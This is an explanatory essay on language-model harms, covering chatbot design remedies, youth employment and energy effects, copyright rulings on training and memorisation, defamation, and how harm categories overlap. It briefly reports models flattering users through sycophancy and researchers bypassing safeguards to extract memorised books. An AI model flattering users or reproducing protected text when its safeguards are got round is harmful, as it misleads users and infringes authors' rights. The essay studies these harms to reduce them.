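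Even a complete transcript isn't enough to identify some other harms. For example, a transcript of a conversation about spreadsheets doesn't show whether the user would otherwise have asked a colleague. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommended studying the interaction between user and model instead of the model alone. Such research is slow, and a developer may replace a model before researchers finish studying it. Velez and colleagues needed twelve weeks, including four for people to get used to the chatbot.

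### Changing the conversation

Some remedies change how the chatbot presents itself. Developers can filter out claims to have feelings or professional qualifications, and offer a range of voices instead of a female default. They can also regularly tell users that they are talking to software. This helps users who think they are talking to a person, but it is unlikely to prevent anthropomorphism, since people respond socially even to chatbots they know are not human.

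To reduce sycophancy, developers can change what training rewards. In the earlier example, suppose better instructions to raters reduce the share who prefer praise from 60% to 45%. With β still at 0.1, the model would then praise only about 12% of flawed plans instead of 98%. Developers can also reward a model for giving an essay the same verdict regardless of who wrote it. They have to be careful about tone, because training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate.

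Chalkidis and Søgaard propose that assistants ask more questions to counter deskilling. A model they instructed to do this responded to a recipe request by asking about the user's ingredients and preferences before giving a full answer. They tried the idea on only three examples and did not test whether it preserves users' skills. Users in a hurry might well switch to a chatbot that answers directly.

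Chalkidis and Søgaard also favour time limits that users cannot dismiss, and point out that companies already cut off free users to save money. In 2026, China announced measures that include time quotas and reminders for users of human-like chatbots. It isn't clear that time is the right thing to limit. Fang and colleagues found that heavier daily users were lonelier. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, giving up AI helped heavy and light users about equally, and people with the oldest accounts benefited most.

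Stricter limits for minors are easier to justify, since children may be less able to judge what a chatbot is. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey which found that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or AI companion. To apply such limits, a company has to know which users are children. It can ask for a date of birth, which a child can make up, or require identity documents, which means collecting more private information from adults too.

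For users in danger, the chatbot can give the number of a crisis line or connect them to a person. It must first recognise the danger, and Chalkidis and Søgaard cite research by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots sometimes failed to. A question about finding a new home for a dog is harmless on its own. It may be a warning sign if the user has spent the past hour saying that life is not worth living, so the software has to assess the whole conversation.

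## Which harms fall on the economy and the environment?

Economic and environmental harms build up from the widespread use of language models, and they can reach people who have never used one. Suppose 500 companies start using a chatbot to translate their product manuals. Every translation is accurate and every company saves money. A freelance translator still loses half her income, though no single reply caused the loss.

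In their 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues illustrated the risks in the other five areas with short exchanges between a user and a model. They gave none for the economic and environmental risks, because these "are not well expressed in the format of a question-answering language agent". For example, a reply's text doesn't show how much energy was used to produce it. If each reply used 0.3 watt-hours (an invented figure), which a 10-watt bulb uses in just under two minutes, a billion replies a day would use about 110 gigawatt-hours a year.

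This family covers jobs, inequality, unequal access, energy and water use, and the income that authors and artists lose to machine-made substitutes. If AI reduces the number of vacancies for everyone, the harm is economic, unlike the discrimination a woman faces when a hiring tool rejects her because of her sex. People who miss out on work because there are fewer vacancies may never learn the reason.

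### Young workers in exposed jobs

AI can reduce employment by doing people's work, or increase it by making that work cheaper. If a model doubles each translator's output, an agency needs half as many translators for the same amount of work, but as many as before if lower prices double demand. According to the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), the net effect is still uncertain.

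Three recent studies compare occupations by their "exposure" to AI, roughly how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the US payroll company ADP. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied France in *Generative AI*, written for the country's central bank, the Banque de France. Mehdi and Frenette (2026) wrote *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* for Statistics Canada.

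| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month, up to June 2026 | People aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, against people of the same age in the other three fifths | Employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace; experienced workers show no comparable gap |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French hires, contract terminations and firms' employment since late 2022 | Young people in more and less exposed occupations; firms that use AI intensively and other firms | Permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations; firms' total employment did not differ significantly |
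| Mehdi and Frenette | Canadian employment, November 2022 to December 2025 | Jobs grouped by exposure to AI and by how well AI complements them | Employment generally grew whatever the exposure |

The US figure of 19% compares young workers in exposed jobs with people the same age in less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and rose by about 10% in the second. For every 1,000 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were about 890 at the end, but there would have been about 1,100 if their employment had grown as fast as the other group's. The shortfall of 210 is 19% of 1,100. It came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals, since young workers in exposed jobs left or lost them less often than before.

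The French and US results conflict less than they appear to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the US sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. Their shortfall in jobs is therefore only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which would be hard to detect in a firm's total headcount. In France, fewer contracts also ended, so firms could hire fewer people without shrinking. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

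Canada fits less well. Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports that Canadian businesses are hiring less regardless of exposure to AI. If hiring falls just as much in jobs that AI can't do, AI is unlikely to be the main cause. The report also says that almost 90% of the firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment. According to MoneySense, a newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI is to blame for the decline in youth hiring. However, the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations than in others. It measured that change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI may explain only part of it.

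### Separating AI from other causes

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the US gap. The comparison with experienced workers rules out some alternatives, because a general slump in exposed industries should have affected older staff too. But it can't rule out a cause that mainly affects young office workers.

One rival explanation is the rise in US interest rates that began in March 2022. Iscenko and Millet (2026), who raised it, called the AI diagnosis "flawed" in a response to an earlier version of the US study. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations stayed at about 18 percentage points. However, their sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

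Remote work is harder to rule out. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that remote work weakens employers' incentives to hire young people. *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (Journal du Net, 2026) points out that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. Adjusting for remote work reduced the US gap only from 18 points to 15. But Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, found that the same kind of adjustment greatly weakened the link with AI.

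Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation makes the biggest difference in the payroll data, halving the gap to 9 points. This is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university. If so, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

The gap also depends on the starting date and the sample. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018–2019. This relative employment has since fallen 30 points, leaving it 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms relative to the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a national survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero.

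The best evidence for AI's involvement comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks to the model from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell where handing tasks to the model was common, and the effect was smaller for older groups. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

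A more direct test would compare similar firms before and after some of them adopted AI, but even this can mislead. Suppose two firms each employ 100 people. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and keeps all its staff, while the other cuts ten jobs. The comparison would suggest that AI is good for employment, despite the loss of ten jobs. The same problem could affect the French comparison between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Researchers could reduce it by comparing whole regions or industries that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to employment, though such cases may be rare.

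On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but nobody can yet say by how much. Genre and Parpais report that, in an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

### Job quality, inequality and access

People can also be worse off without losing their jobs. Weidinger and colleagues point to warehouses, where robots removed some dangerous and dull tasks but left some workers with a faster pace, tighter control and less human contact. A customer service agent could similarly go from talking to customers to checking a model's replies all day, with no change in employment figures.

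Weidinger and colleagues thought rising inequality might be a greater risk than mass unemployment. AI could create a few well-paid jobs in research and many poorly paid jobs monitoring its output. Suppose 100 people each earn $30,000, and after AI arrives, ten of them earn $90,000 and the other 90 earn $25,000. Average pay has risen by 5%, to $31,500, but 90 people earn less than before.

The changes may also affect men and women unequally. In *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*, Loupia (2026) reports that women hold about 63% of the 4.5 million French jobs most exposed to generative AI, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial jobs are the most exposed. Exposure gives policymakers some idea of where to look for harm, but exposed workers may also benefit, for example if AI helps an accountant do more valuable work.

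Other people may lose out because they can't use AI. They may lack a fast internet connection, a suitable device, the necessary skills or a model that works well in their language. Price can also be a barrier, since a $20 monthly subscription is 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly income but 10% of a $200 one. Weidinger and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which companies build applications for groups the model already serves well, so the groups it serves badly fall further behind. For example, a lack of useful products in Javanese can hold back a whole economy, beyond the harm that a poor answer does to one user.

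Use of generative AI already varies greatly within rich countries. Canadian HR Reporter's *How many Canadian workers are using GenAI?* reports that 65.6% of workers in professional, scientific and technical services used it at work in the year to March 2026, compared with 16.3% in accommodation and food services. This gap doesn't prove unequal access, because a cook may have little use for a chatbot. To test for unequal access, researchers would have to ask how many people wanted to use AI but couldn't.

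### Electricity and water

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, as Enlit World reported in April 2026. In November, Asianet Newsable reported that the agency projects 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030 under governments' stated policies. Both totals include data centres that stream films, process bank payments and store photographs.

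AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase of 515 terawatt-hours, or about 386 terawatt-hours. That growth alone would make AI's share of the 2030 total at least 39%, and the electricity AI already used in 2025 would raise it further. Language models are only part of this, since AI facilities also run other systems, such as image generators.

Most of the debate in 2021 was about the energy needed to train models, but running them may use more. Weidinger and colleagues cited Amazon's estimate that 90% of the demand for machine learning on its cloud service came from running models, and a similar figure from the chip company Nvidia. Both figures are the companies' own, predate ChatGPT and cover all kinds of machine learning, not just language models.

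The damage depends on where the electricity comes from. A coal plant that emits 800 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour emits 800,000 tonnes per terawatt-hour. A mostly renewable supply could plausibly emit 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 50,000 tonnes per terawatt-hour.

Data centres also use fresh water for cooling. Carbon dioxide has much the same effect on the climate wherever it is released, but the harm from water use depends on the place. Taking a million litres a day from a large river may make little difference, while taking the same amount from a shrinking aquifer could leave farmers short of water. A global average of water use per query would not show these local differences in harm.

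### Jevons' paradox

Greater efficiency doesn't always reduce total energy use. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they made it worthwhile to use steam power for more things. The arithmetic for a chatbot is simple:

total energy = number of queries × energy per query

The table continues the invented example of a billion queries a day at 0.3 watt-hours each.

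| Situation | Queries a day | Energy per query | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 1 billion | 0.30 Wh | 300 MWh |
| Energy per query halves, use unchanged | 1 billion | 0.15 Wh | 150 MWh |
| Energy per query halves, use doubles | 2 billion | 0.15 Wh | 300 MWh |
| Energy per query halves, use triples | 3 billion | 0.15 Wh | 450 MWh |

If energy per query halves and use triples, total energy rises by half. The saving disappears as soon as use doubles.

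The rise in energy use is an example of Jevons' paradox only if the improvement caused the extra queries. Suppose the chatbot's growing popularity would have brought use to 2.5 billion queries a day anyway. Without the improvement, those queries would have needed 750 megawatt-hours, so the improvement saved 300 megawatt-hours even though the total went up. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how much more people use a chatbot when it becomes cheaper or faster.

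Weidinger and colleagues warned of the same effect in training. A developer that finds a way to train a model with half the energy may use the saving to train a much larger one.

### Remedies outside the model

Changing a model's replies does little to reduce most of these harms. Making a chatbot more polite would not help a translator who is losing work to it, and making it more accurate would worsen the loss. The main remedies therefore depend on governments, employers and energy suppliers.

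The French Treasury wants public authorities to help affected workers change occupation. It also wants authorities to help firms adopt AI, because it worries that France will fall behind its competitors. If AI mainly reduces hiring, measures such as redundancy pay will miss many of the people affected, because they were never hired. Subsidies for apprenticeships or first jobs would reach more of them.

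Governments can speed up the supply of low-carbon electricity and charge for emissions, and for water where it is scarce. These charges also limit Jevons' paradox, in which efficiency gains make a resource cheaper to use and so increase total use, because they offset some of the fall in price. To widen access to AI, governments can pay for internet connections, devices and training, or provide AI services through schools and libraries.

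Developers still have some influence. They decide which languages to support and what to charge in poorer countries. They can design products that help workers instead of replacing them, though an employer who wants to replace workers may buy from a competitor. They can also build data centres where clean power and water are plentiful, and publish how much power and water they use.

Developers can cut energy use by sending simple questions to a smaller model. If 80% of queries go to a model that needs a tenth of the energy, average energy per query falls to 28% of its former level (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28). Total energy use then falls unless the number of queries grows more than 3.6-fold.

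## Why do intellectual property and legal harms form a family?

Intellectual property and legal harms occur when a model's training or output violates someone's legal rights. Suppose a developer copies a novelist's book to train a chatbot. One user then gets the chatbot to print a whole chapter, and another has it write a new thriller in her style, which he sells online for a dollar. The novelist has lost some control over her work, and perhaps some sales, even though nobody insulted her or revealed a secret about her and neither user meant her any harm.

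DeepMind's six areas cover only part of this. Weidinger and colleagues listed imitations like the thriller among the economic harms but did not give word-for-word copying its own area.

### Two meanings of legal harm

The framework in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* covers such cases by adding "legal harms" to five kinds of harm from earlier work. The new category is for output that is illegal to generate or own in some countries, such as blasphemy, written child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text. Each risk card names who may suffer each kind of harm. On the card for hate speech, readers suffer psychological harm and the targeted group suffers social harm. The legal harm falls on the party that breaks the law, which is the publisher if it prints the text without disavowing it.

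Atkinson and Morrison (2024), in *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also write mainly from the point of view of companies that might be sued. They counted the claims in 29 lawsuits against prominent AI companies and found seven that appeared at least four times. Four concern copyright, and the others are negligence, unfair competition and unjust enrichment, which means profiting unfairly at someone else's expense. They added 30 more speculative claims, and cautioned that common claims aren't necessarily strong.

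Atkinson and Morrison argue that legal risks need their own taxonomy because companies have survived most of the known ethical harms, while losing a class action could destroy them. That is a good reason for a company to list legal risks separately. But a company that has to pay for what it took has not been wronged, so it seems better to define this family by the people whose rights the company or its users violated.

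### Copying works for training

A developer has to copy a book to train a model on it, and copyright gives the author control over most copying. In the US, a developer can infringe copyright without knowing it. The main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors, none of them decisive on its own: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the work's market or value.

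The table lists five important rulings on copying by AI developers.

| Case | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | US district court, California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but building a library of pirated copies was not |
| Kadrey v. Meta | US district court, California, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, on the evidence these authors presented |
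| Getty Images v. Stability AI | High Court, London, November 2025 | An image model was not itself an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Regional court, Munich, November 2025 | Song lyrics that a model had memorised were infringing copies |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | US appeals court, September 2026 | Copying a rival's material to train a competing search tool was not fair use |

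In Bartz, Judge William Alsup considered the training separately from how Anthropic had obtained the books. Anthropic settled the piracy claim for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The Associated Press's *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026, and that authors or publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books. The first payments were due by 15 November, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026).

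The settlement is large because of the piracy. Alsup had also ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At an assumed $20 each, 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. On his reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of every book owes the authors nothing more for training.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models damaged the market for their books. But he thought training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that, after the two decisions, whether training is fair use would still depend on the facts of later cases. The US Copyright Office had reached a similar view in May 2025, reporting that some training may be fair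 use and some may not.

The Ross case is the best example so far of training that fails the test. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write short summaries of the points of law in court decisions. Ross hired a company that used thousands of these summaries to write questions for about 25,000 training documents. Ross then advertised its search tool as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's tool only returned passages from existing court decisions, so the ruling doesn't directly settle cases about chatbots, which write new text. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers expect the parties in those cases to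 test how far the ruling's reasoning extends.

The next major ruling may come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is presiding over roughly a dozen combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times. In September 2026, the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI and Microsoft argue that models learn from works without reproducing them, while the publishers argue that the companies copied their work, without a licence, to make competing products. In November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Writers' organisations are divided, with PEN America supporting the publishers and Authors Alliance supporting OpenAI. The US government has also backed OpenAI's defence.

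A great deal of money depends on the answer. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If every one of those works qualified, the minimum would be

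10,800,000 × $750 = $8.1 billion

and the ordinary maximum would be $324 billion. The real figure could be far lower, since many works may not qualify and the publishers may lose.

It is harder to say what an author loses when a developer merely trains on her book. She loses a licence fee only if the law requires a licence, so it is circular to count the fee as her loss. The law professor Matthew Sag (2026) raises a version of this problem in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, which supports neither side in the New York case. He argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for "transformative" uses, meaning those with a new purpose, and that chatbot training is highly transformative.

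### Reproducing works in output

If a chatbot prints a chapter of the novel, the author's loss is easier to see, because a reader who has the chapter may not buy the book. The chatbot can print the chapter because its model has memorised it, and memorisation also lets models leak private data.

To reproduce a long passage, a model must give each correct token a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.9, the chance of producing 100 correct tokens in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. At 0.99, it is 37%. A model that regularly reproduces whole pages has therefore stored them in some form, because guessing from a writer's style would not be accurate enough.

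*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the first Harry Potter novel four commercial models would output in long, nearly exact passages. The figure was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, so these figures show what determined people could obtain, and ordinary users would see far less. Harry Potter is also one of the most copied books on the web, and models could probably reproduce much less of a little-known novel. Developers have since replaced all four models.

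Courts have disagreed about whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. A London judge found that Stability AI's image model did not store Getty's photographs. A Munich court concluded that the parameters of ChatGPT's model contained the lyrics of nine German songs, after GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that simple requests made ChatGPT reproduce them. The cases differed in evidence as well as law, because lyrics are short and it is easy to check whether a model has reproduced them exactly. If the Munich view prevails, a developer could infringe copyright before any user asks for the lyrics.

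The other dispute is about who is responsible for the output. A Munich court rejected OpenAI's argument that users were responsible because they had asked for the lyrics. A Californian judge, Eumi Lee, is considering the same question for 499 songs. The publishers argue that Anthropic infringed their rights both by training Claude on the lyrics and by reproducing them in its output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that the training was fair use and that users cause any output of lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

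Blaming users may not be enough to protect a company under US law. Atkinson and Morrison explain that a company can be liable for someone else's infringement if it could have controlled the infringement and profited directly from it. A developer that charges for a chatbot and could have installed a filter may meet both conditions. A company can also be liable if it knows about the infringement and materially contributes to it.

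Lee's view is hard to predict. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing on 21 October 2026 she seemed open to treating training on lyrics as fair use, and that she seemed open to the possibility that "mash-up" lyrics, which mix several songs, might be too. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output involved.

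Authors have had less success with claims about missing credits. Section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids removing details such as an author's name in order to enable or hide infringement. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the dismissal of such claims against the makers of an AI coding model, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Atkinson and Morrison had predicted that such claims would be hard to win, because a plaintiff has to prove knowledge or intent and courts seemed to require an exact copy.

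### Lawful substitutes

A thriller that imitates a novelist's style may hurt her more than a copied chapter, even if it contains none of her sentences. Copyright protects her words but not her style or general ideas. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues compared such imitation to "patent-busting", which means making something different enough to avoid a patent but similar enough to replace the original. A year later, they cited GPT-2's stories in the style of Neil Gaiman and poems in the style of Maya Angelou as evidence. These examples showed that imitation was possible, but not that either writer had lost any sales.

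Suppose 100 novelists each sell 1,000 thrillers a year. Other people then publish 10,000 machine-written thrillers, which sell five copies each, and each sale replaces one of the novelists' sales. The novelists lose 50,000 sales, half their total. No single machine-written book does noticeable damage, and if one novelist had kept her work out of the training data, the model would have written almost as well.

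Lawyers call this effect "market dilution", and they disagree about whether it counts against fair use. Chhabria thought it could, since the fourth factor concerns the effect on the market and copying the books helped make the flood possible. Alsup dismissed the idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Sag argues that copyright, which gives rights to individuals, is a poor fit for a speculative harm to authors as a group, but he accepts that some "indirect expressive substitution" might count in the right circumstances.

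Sag's objection fits the thriller example well, because the harm is real but no novelist can trace her loss to the copying of her own book. The Ross case was much simpler because one product was built to replace another. As of early December 2026, authors who lose sales to machine-written substitutes can't rely on US copyright law to compensate them. Unless judges accept market dilution, their loss belongs with the economic harms.

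### Defamation

Outside intellectual property, the main legal harm from a model's output is defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The model generates it in the same way as any other hallucination. The person it harms may never have used a chatbot.

The best-known decided case is Walters v. OpenAI. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and the summary included a made-up accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters, who had no connection with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI in Georgia, and the court ruled for the company in May 2025. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and Riehl soon established that the claim was false. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that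 OpenAI was at fault or that he had lost anything.

This decision comes from one state court and concerns an unusually careful reader. A tenant would have a stronger case if a landlord turned her away because a chatbot had called her a thief. But she would have to find out why he had rejected her, and chatbot conversations are private, so many victims of such statements will probably never sue.

### Is illegality a kind of harm?

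One objection to this family is that lawbreaking results from harms that already belong to other families. A biased hiring tool may violate employment law, but the harm to the rejected applicant is discrimination. Defamation is misinformation about a person, and a leaked medical record is an information hazard. Hate speech would threaten its targets just as much if the law against it were repealed. Laws also differ between countries, so a category based on illegality would include blasphemy in some places but not in others.

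Defenders of the category can reply that rights holders are distinct victims with distinct remedies. When a chatbot accurately reproduces a chapter for a reader who wanted it, no other family describes the wrong very well. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) places copyright infringement under misuse, but someone who asks for song lyrics for a wedding intends no harm. Economic harm is a closer fit, yet the owners of the pirated books in Bartz could claim their $3,000 without proving a lost sale. Rights holders can also permit the copying by selling a licence, whereas nobody can permit a slur on behalf of everyone it targets.

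Copyright exists only because of law, but so does most property, and the owner of a stolen bicycle is still wronged. The reply therefore seems right for intellectual property, but it is much weaker for the rest of the category. Although a defamed person has a separate remedy, the error has the same cause as other misinformation and the same technical fixes apply. Hate speech, fraud and discrimination already belong to other families, so "illegal" is better used as a label on those cases. The "Legal and Rights" tier in the AIR 2024 taxonomy raises the same difficulty.

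### Licences, opt-outs, filters and indemnities

A licence is an agreement that lets a developer use a work, usually for payment. OpenAI has licensed articles from news organisations including the Associated Press and News Corp. One of the main disputes in the New York case is whether licensing could cover everything in a training dataset. Sag argues that licensing is impossible at the scale of the internet, while the Human Consent Foundation and the talent firm Creative Artists Agency argue in a brief that training licences are workable. If each agreement took $100 of staff time, licensing 10.8 million works one by one would cost $1.08 billion before any author was paid. A collective licence, in which an organisation such as GEMA negotiates for thousands of members, avoids most of that cost. It works less well for forum posts and blogs because most of their authors don't belong to such an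 organisation.

With an opt-out, developers may use a work unless its owner objects. EU law allows copying for text and data mining on this basis, and owners of online works have to object in a form that software can read. An opt-out is cheaper for developers than asking permission, but it puts the burden on authors. A novelist can put a notice on her own website but not on a pirate site that carries her book. An objection also comes too late for models already trained.

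An output filter compares a model's text with a collection of protected works and blocks long matches. GitHub's programming assistant, for example, has an optional filter that suppresses suggestions matching public code. A filter can block a chapter copied from a novel, but not a close paraphrase or a new thriller that imitates the novelist's work, and it does nothing about the copies made for training. The developer also has to choose the minimum length of match to block. A minimum of ten words would block many lawful quotations in a book review, while a minimum of 500 would let through most song lyrics.

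An indemnity is a developer's promise to cover a customer's legal costs. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright claims and pay any damages, as long as they had used the built-in filters. This doesn't directly help authors, but it moves the cost of infringement to the company that chooses the training data and designs the filters, which gives that company a reason to prevent infringement.

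## Where do the families overlap, and can people sort cases consistently?

The seven families overlap mainly because their definitions rest on different criteria. The same case can count as misinformation because of what the model wrote and as misuse because of what a person wanted.

| Family | Question that decides membership | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and hate speech | Does the output demean a social group or treat it worse than others? | Content |
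| Information hazards | Does the output reveal something true and sensitive? | Content |
| Misinformation | Is the output false or misleading, without anyone meaning to deceive? | Content |
| Misuse | Did someone use the model in order to cause harm? | Intent |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Did the harm come about through conversation with the system? | Channel |
| Socioeconomic harms | Does the harm build up across an economy or the environment? | Level |
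| Intellectual property and legal harms | Did the training or the output violate someone's legal rights? | Rule broken |

One event can meet several of these criteria, but a few boundaries are firmer. Strictly, the same statement can't be both an information hazard and misinformation, and a deliberate falsehood counts as misuse instead of misinformation.

Categories often overlap in schemes of this kind. *The AI risk repository* draws on 74 documents about AI risks, and many of their taxonomies were designed more for broad coverage than for mutually exclusive categories.

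### The gendered assistant

DeepMind's original taxonomy contains an example of overlap. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a man called Jack asking an assistant called Jannine to book a table for dinner. The assistant agrees and adds, "your wish is my command". This content stereotypes women as servants, which would normally count as discrimination. The taxonomy instead lists it under human-computer interaction, because the stereotype comes from the design of a conversational product, such as its name and voice.

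This choice makes practical sense because a company can rename the assistant without changing the training data, and a filter for insults to women would not flag the reply. But design may be only part of the cause. Weidinger and colleagues cite a distinction between an assistant that introduces a stereotype and one that agrees with a user's stereotype. Renaming Jannine would not stop the model from agreeing with a sexist remark, a habit it could have learned from its training text.

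The 2021 report also describes a user who asks which members of parliament would be most open to a bribe. The user intends harm, but the example appears under information hazards because a correct answer would reveal sensitive information. Anyone who looked for misuse only under the misuse heading would miss it.

### One accusation, several families

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a Dr Marsh, and it replies that the medical regulator struck Marsh off for fraud. In the basic version of this invented case, the accusation is false, the model made up the sentence, and the patient means no harm and has no particular attachment to the chatbot. The table changes one fact at a time and keeps the others the same unless the change affects them.

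| Fact changed | Families that apply | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Misinformation | The accusation is false and nobody meant to deceive |
| The accusation is true, and the regulator has published it | Probably none | Patients have good reason to know |
| The accusation is true, but appears only in a confidential file | Information hazards | The chatbot has revealed something private |
| The user is a rival who asked for a false accusation to post online | Misuse | The user wants to deceive people and harm Marsh |
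| The chatbot copied a whole newspaper article that made the false accusation | Misinformation; intellectual property | The answer is false and may also infringe the newspaper's copyright |
| The patient depends emotionally on the chatbot and cancels her treatment because she trusts it | Misinformation; human-computer interaction | The answer is false, and the relationship made her believe it |

The case is no longer misinformation if the accusation is true or the user is malicious. If it involves copying or emotional dependence, it is still misinformation but also belongs to a second family. If the seventh family also includes defamation, every version with a false accusation belongs to that family.

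Distributional discrimination would appear only across many doctors, for example if the chatbot invented such accusations against 2% of doctors with Nigerian names and 1% of the others. The socioeconomic family would apply to effects on an even larger scale, for example if so many patients chose doctors through chatbots that small practices across the country lost their income.

Cases are hard to sort partly because one event can harm several people in different ways. Marsh loses her reputation, the patient misses treatment, and the newspaper loses control of its article. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, describes a real example from its collection of 499 incidents. A Colorado lawyer filed a motion citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up, and the court denied it. The paper records two causes (hallucination and improper use), two harms (to reputation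 and to civil liberties) and two people affected (the lawyer and his client).

### Agreement beyond chance

If two people sort the same cases into families, they will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, the measure used for the replies about disability in DisaBench, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category.

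Suppose two people each sort the same 100 incidents into misinformation and misuse. Each puts 50 in each category, and they agree on 80. By chance, they would both choose misinformation for 25 incidents and misuse for another 25, so Pₑ is 0.5 and κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Now suppose each person puts 90 incidents under misuse and ten under misinformation, and they again agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ falls to −0.11. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but, with two categories, estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the two people put in one category.

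| How each person divides 100 cases | Cases agreed on | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90 and 10 | 80 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

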